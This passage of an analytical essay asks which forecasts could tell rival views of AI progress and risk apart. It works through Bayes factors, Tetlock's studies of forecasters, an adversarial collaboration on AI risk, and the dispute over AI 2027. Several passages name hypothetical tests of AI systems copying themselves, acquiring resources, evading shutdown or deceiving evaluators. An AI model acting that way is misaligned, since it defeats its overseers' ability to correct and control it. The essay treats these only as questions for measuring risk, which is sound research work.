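If models can't reason, customers should be disappointed sooner, which makes a fall somewhat more likely. If they can, investors have more reason to borrow heavily and bid up prices, which also makes a fall more likely. These effects nearly cancel, so the fall is almost no evidence about whether models can reason, and the proofs of 2026 are far better evidence on that question. The fall is moderate evidence that the business is unsound, mainly because the companies depended on borrowed money and on their own supplier.

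Later news weakened even that. Marcus had written that selling shares in Anthropic during a crash "won't be easy". On 19 November, three days after his post, Anthropic raised $81 billion in a record stock market launch, according to HN Predictions' *The Ledger* (2026), a site that compares news events with old forecasts. Nvidia reinstated Huang four days later.

A successful launch doesn't prove that Anthropic is a sound business, since investors also buy overpriced shares in a bubble. If the launch had a 30 per cent chance of succeeding in an unsound industry and a 50 per cent chance in a sound one, its success would lower the probability that the industry is unsound from 71 per cent, for someone who had reached that figure after the fall, to 60 per cent.

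## Which forecasts would tell the rival views of AI apart?

The fall in AI shares in November 2026 was moderate evidence on one claim about the industry's finances. Most events do even less to distinguish the rival views of AI, partly because people explain away the forecasts they got wrong. The camps also often expect the same things over the next few years and disagree mainly about what comes later.

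### Almost right

In the research behind *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock also studied how experts reacted to the outcome. He had asked many of them beforehand how confident they were in their own view of a situation, how probable their forecast was if that view was correct, and how probable it was if the most influential rival view was correct instead. From those answers he could calculate a Bayes factor and work out how far each expert should change their mind by their own standards.

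Experts whose forecasts came true grew more confident, while those whose forecasts failed changed their minds much less than they should have, given their own estimates. If people gain confidence from correct forecasts but lose little from failed ones, every school of thought can grow more confident over the years, including schools that contradict one another.

Tetlock counted seven defences that experts used when their forecasts failed. Some said that the conditions they had assumed never arose, that an outside shock had intervened, that the forecast had almost come true, or that only the timing was off. Others said that politics is too unpredictable to forecast, that they had been right to err on the safe side, or that improbable things sometimes happen.

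For example, experts who had thought in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would keep power tended to stress that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 nearly succeeded. They argued that it might have worked if the plotters had been more resolute and less drunk. Those who had expected Quebec to leave Canada could point to the 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by about one percentage point.

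Any of these defences may be true. But if the coup nearly succeeded, the experts who had forecast the party's fall were nearly wrong, and experts whose forecasts came true rarely said that they had nearly been wrong. The people most confident in a failed forecast also used the defences most. The timing defence is common in AI debates too. Kurzweil moved his date for life expectancy from about 2011 to 2029, and Marcus has conceded only that the bubble lasted longer than he expected.

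### Judging a question before the answer arrives

People can avoid some of this by choosing better questions. If one camp gives an event a probability of 50 per cent and another gives it 45, the result will favour the first camp by a factor of only about 1.1 if the event happens, and the second by about the same factor if it doesn't. They can work this out beforehand, so they needn't spend a year waiting for the result.

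| First camp | Second camp | Factor if it happens | Factor if it doesn't | Average change for an undecided reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 1.1 | 0.91 | 2.5 points |
| 60% | 10% | 6 | 0.44 | 25 points |
| 16% | 8% | 2 | 0.91 | 4 points |
| 6% | 1% | 6 | 0.95 | 2.5 points |

To calculate the last column of the second row, we start with a reader who gives each camp's view a 50 per cent chance of being right. That reader should give the event a 35 per cent chance. If it happens, their confidence in the camp that thought it more likely rises by about 36 points, and if it doesn't, that confidence falls by about 19. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, the average change is 25 points. For an undecided reader, this average always equals half the gap between the two camps' probabilities for the event.

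The Olympiad bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano, in the third row, was a weak question from the start. The event in the last row would be strong evidence if it happened, but it probably won't, and the camps will learn almost nothing if it doesn't.

A large gap is not enough, however. The event also has to bear on the claim that the camps are arguing about.

### Eight weeks of looking for a test

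*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed the tournament with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would settle the matter. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

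The project had 22 participants. Eleven were experts worried about AI, recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the effective altruism movement. The other 11, nine superforecasters and two experts, thought a catastrophe very unlikely. Rosenberg and colleagues call them sceptics, but "doubters" is less confusing, because they doubted the danger while still expecting the technology to advance. Their median probability that AI will outperform people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 was 90 per cent, slightly above the worried group's 88.

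The participants disagreed about whether AI will cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. At the start, the median worried participant gave this a 25 per cent chance and the median doubter 0.1 per cent. Over eight weeks, they read, argued online and on video calls, and proposed questions about events that would mostly be settled by 2030. They then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened.

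The table gives the median answers to four of these questions. The factor is the one in favour of the worried group, and the last column gives that group's estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

| Event by 2030 | Worried | Doubters | Factor if it happens | Risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government requires tests of AI systems before release | 80% | 10% | 8 | 21% / 21% |
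| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25 | 25% / 23% |
| AI solves one of the most famous open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 20% / 24% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the problem of making AI do what people intend | 5% | 5% | 1 | 2% / 24% |

The groups disagreed strongly about compulsory testing, but neither thought it would change the risk. They considered a theoretical solution equally unlikely. Such a solution would have removed most of the worried group's fear but would not have changed the median doubter's view.

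AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, which should settle the mathematics question. The doubters had given this twice the probability that the worried group did, so the result favours the doubters by a factor of 2. These forecasts count against citing the result as a vindication of those who fear AI. They are weak evidence, though, since each participant spent about ten minutes on most questions, and both groups said the result would barely affect their view of the danger.

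The question about evaluators was the best one for bringing the groups' views closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a typical pair of participants, whom they call by the pseudonyms Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (doubter) | Yael (worried) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
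| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A positive finding would widen the gap between the two, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake's view would hardly change. The gap would narrow only without such a finding. Their combined estimate of the chance of a positive finding is 22 per cent, so the expected gap afterwards is about 21.7 points. Using a logarithmic measure, Rosenberg and colleagues expect disagreement to fall by about 5 per cent.

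This disappointing result is partly due to arithmetic. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1 per cent chance can't consistently expect to become much more worried. They can give at most a 10 per cent chance to news that would raise their estimate to 1 per cent, because 10 per cent of 1 per cent is already 0.1 per cent. If a single question could be relied on to close most of the gap, the two groups would already disagree less.

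Among the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people on its own side would change their minds. The worried group would update if well-known alignment researchers halved their risk estimates, but the median doubter would not. The doubters would update most if superforecasters became worried. Participants probably took such a change as a sign of new evidence, but they trusted only their own side to read it correctly.

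### How far to trust the result

The participants' answers about what would change their minds were not very stable. One question was about AI causing two disasters, the second much worse than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median worried participant put the risk of catastrophe at 37 per cent if this happened. After about an hour's thought, the median was 17 per cent, which was lower than the group's starting point, perhaps because such disasters would alarm governments into acting.

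Participants also changed their minds for reasons they had not expected. The worried group's median estimate of the risk fell from 25 to 20 per cent during the project, while the doubters' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk. Yet worried participants had often forecast that new policies would not change their estimates much.

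The choice of which catastrophe to forecast matters too. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* objected to its focus on extinction, which they thought perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. When the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the groups' medians were 40 and 30 per cent. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the doubters by 2450. Much of the dispute is therefore about the speed of change, which people can measure before a catastrophe happens.

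Adversarial collaborations in other fields rarely produce conversions either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of participants, about 34 per cent reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a study from a collaboration between rival theories of consciousness, points to a cause. Researchers want experiments on which every theory makes a prediction, and this can lead them to tests that are peripheral to all of the theories. Questions about AI that both camps are willing to answer may likewise be peripheral to both views.

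### What the authors of *AI 2027* and their critics agree on

Two widely read accounts of AI's future appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, presented a scenario of an intelligence explosion. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

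That July, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and couldn't find any. Both groups then wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, who had brought them together.

They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, which they defined as AI able to do virtually everything that top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They thought AI might beat experts on all the main benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. None of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They also agreed that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, it would not be a normal technology.

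The two sides' agreement limits what either can claim from events. Both forecast when AI systems will approach the maximum score on benchmarks, and an AI agent buying a ticket to London by mistake would be consistent with both views.

One of their shared forecasts has already held up badly. Both sides thought AI would probably not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029, but AI wrote proofs of long-open conjectures in 2026. Since both sides signed the forecast, the miss doesn't clearly favour either. It may help the *AI 2027* side, which agreed "only barely" that strong AGI was unlikely before 2029. But nobody recorded either side's probability for such discoveries, so we can't calculate how much the miss favours one view over the other.

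### Grading *AI 2027*

Part of the trust in *AI 2027* came from an earlier success. In 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* observed that a reader who missed the date might take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. OpenAI hired him a year later. This track record is a fairly good reason to trust his forecasts, because the scenario made many claims at a time when few people were trying to. It also had misses. For example, Kokotajlo has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared in 2021.

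AI Futures Project, the organisation that Kokotajlo founded, graded its own newer scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found that progress on the measurable forecasts had been roughly 65 per cent as fast as predicted. At that rate, what the scenario placed in March 2027, 23 months after publication, would arrive in March 2028, after about 35 months.

The grades behind the average vary widely. The lowest, 17 per cent, was for "uplift", or how much AI speeds up AI research. That looks like the most damaging miss, because the intelligence explosion depends on uplift. In the comments on a review by the newsletter Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo and Lifland explained that they had mostly revised their estimate of the starting point, because they now thought AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they had believed when they wrote the scenario. Kokotajlo said uplift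 had since grown about as fast as they expected.

This resembles one of Tetlock's defences, since it keeps the predicted trend and attributes the discrepancy to something else, though it may still be correct. Lifland admitted that nobody can observe uplift directly and that their figures are educated guesses, so uplift is a poor measure for deciding between the rival views.

Revenue is easier to check. *AI 2027* depicted the leading AI company reaching $55 billion a year in 2026, and by that spring the industry's revenue was ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo argued that revenue matters more than most benchmarks, because customers pay for abilities they can use. *Second Thoughts* replied that sales were extremely high for such a young technology but extremely low for one as capable as its test scores implied. Both descriptions fit, but only *AI 2027* had forecast a revenue figure beforehand.

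### The model behind the dates

In June 2025, the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the model the authors had used to estimate when AI would match the best human programmers. The model relied on *time horizons*, a measure from METR. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the longest tasks it can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

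One version of the model assumed that the time horizon would double in about four and a half months, and that each later doubling would take 10 per cent less time than the one before. The total time for any number of doublings is then:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

As titotal showed, this curve gives nearly the same date for almost any level of present ability, because the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whether it started at a second or a day. The date therefore depended mostly on the curve's shape, which the forecasters had chosen partly on theoretical grounds. They had reasons to expect some acceleration, but several other curves fitted the few past measurements about as well.

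This criticism matters for how much correct forecasts support the model, as well as for the dates. If a model would have forecast nearly the same date regardless of what AI could do in 2025, being right about AI in 2025 is little evidence for that date. Lifland accepted several of titotal's points, and the team later replaced the model.

The authors' forecasts have since moved later and then earlier. When they published the scenario, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen put their median dates for strong AGI at 2028, 2031 and 2031, so the scenario was already faster than they expected. By November 2025 their medians had become later, at 2030, 2035 and 2033. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo changed his median for an earlier milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is the point at which a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop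 using AI for programming. The AI Futures Project reported another small move toward earlier dates that summer.

The group sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

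The authors revised their forecast as a forecaster should, although critics could say that the date moves whenever it needs to. They published numbers each time, and moved them later when progress disappointed them and earlier when it sped up. The return to 2027 does not mean that the original scenario was right, because the new forecast is not settled either.

### What early hits say about the later chapters

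A reader of the Second Thoughts review called *AI 2027* "really two stories". The first, in which progress continues until early 2027 much as it has so far, can come true without the second, in which AI suddenly takes over most office work.

The two sides largely agree about where their dispute lies. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project calls its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". It expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and to become capable enough to make its critics' calculations irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles outside the laboratory to limit such a loop, because AI also has to learn from use in the real world.

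The 2025 chapter of *AI 2027* did little to tell the rival views apart. *AI 2027* forecast that AI agents would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025. That was close to the median forecast for the end of the year in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed. In that survey, how accurately people forecast benchmarks had little to do with when they expected human-level AI. If what happened in 2025 was 50 per cent likely on the explosive view and 45 per cent likely on the normal one, it favours the explosive view by a factor of about 1.1, as in the first row of the earlier table.

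Second Thoughts originally said that the two views "do not diverge" until strong AGI arrives. Lifland objected that this would mean no evidence could distinguish them before then, and the author added the word "much". Lifland expects useful evidence to appear earlier, but he worries that people won't revise their views because there may be no obviously decisive piece of evidence.

The November forecast is a much better test than anything in the 2025 chapter. Suppose *AI 2027* gives a 50 per cent chance, the middle of its range, that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years, so suppose they would say 2 per cent. If it happens, the result favours *AI 2027* by a factor of 25. If it doesn't, the factor is 0.51, and an undecided reader's confidence in *AI 2027* should fall from 50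 to 34 per cent. That would not refute the explosive view, but it would weaken it more than any result so far.

### Writing better questions

The exception for a deliberate slowdown still needs fixing. Companies might delay their models for many reasons, and if 2027 passes without a breakthrough, the authors could say that the conditions were not met. They could prevent this dispute by stating now how long a delay must be to count. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a review of Aschenbrenner's essays, does something similar by listing in advance the evidence that would reverse each of its verdicts. It rates three of the major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as open or too early to judge.

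Critics need to state probabilities too, because a Bayes factor requires one from each side. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. If they also said how probable they think that is, and by when, readers could calculate how strongly its arrival or absence counts as evidence.

Forecasts should also name the mechanism. "AI will improve quickly in 2027" could come true because of AI systems doing research, larger computers or a single clever idea, and only the first supports the loop. A conditional question separates the views better. For example, if AI leads most of the research at a top company for a year, will that company's models improve at least three times as fast as in 2025? Believers in the loop might say 70 per cent and doubters 15, so a yes would multiply the odds in the believers' favour by 4.7 and a no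 would multiply them by 0.35. If AI never leads most of the research, the question is void, so neither side gains or loses from its view of when that would happen.

The answer to a conditional question can link two things without showing that one causes the other. In Alexander's example, forecasters say that the economy will probably do badly if the Democrats win. That doesn't mean the Democrats would harm it, because a bad economy may cause them to win. Similarly, a company where AI leads the research may also have bought far more computing power, which could explain its progress.

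The Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 study asked about only one event at a time, so it couldn't show how people would react to several surprises together. The institute later used AI experts' forecasts to build a tree of conditional probabilities, in which each answer leads to the next question. AI systems could help separate causes by forecasting every combination of the relevant conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team but manageable for a machine. But the experts Alexander interviewed thought AI was still worse at conditional questions than the best people.

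### Can anyone test a forecast of a catastrophe?

Some people object that these forecasts can't settle the most important disagreement, which is about human extinction, because extinction could happen only once and nobody would be left to record who was right. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness, so a single probability may be the wrong tool.

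CSET gives the example of a die that you know has a star on one face and might have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and at most four in six, and the method calls these bounds "belief" and "plausibility". Such a range is more honest than a precise guess, and it can narrow as people learn more. But a very wide range, like any vague forecast, can earn the forecaster little credit.

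Waiting for the outcome would in any case be a poor test, since we would learn less from 74 years of safety than from a good question about the next two. Suppose one view gives a catastrophe by 2100 a 20 per cent chance and the other 0.12 per cent, as the two groups did at the end of the institute's project. A safe century would then be 0.8 times as likely under the first view as under the second (80 divided by 99.88), so it would lower an undecided reader's confidence in the first view only from 50 to 44 per cent.

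Scientists accept forecasts of unique events when the theory behind them has passed tests elsewhere. Astronomers can forecast how the Sun will swell and die because they have seen many other stars at each stage. We can't observe other civilisations building advanced AI, but we can test the steps in the argument for AI risk, such as whether AI systems resist shutdown, whether they deceive their evaluators, and whether methods for controlling them keep working as the systems become more able. The median doubter's estimate of the risk would have risen from 0.1 to 1 per cent if evaluators found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown.

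People who refuse to state such forecasts still rely on them. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director points out that anyone who debates a policy on AI risk already assumes that the risk is large enough to matter. Stating the assumption lets others examine it, even if they can't examine the final outcome.

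Most of the questions from the 2023 project will have answers by 2030, and Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much to trust the more accurate group about 2100 at that point. The participants estimated that the answer to any one question should not change their views much.
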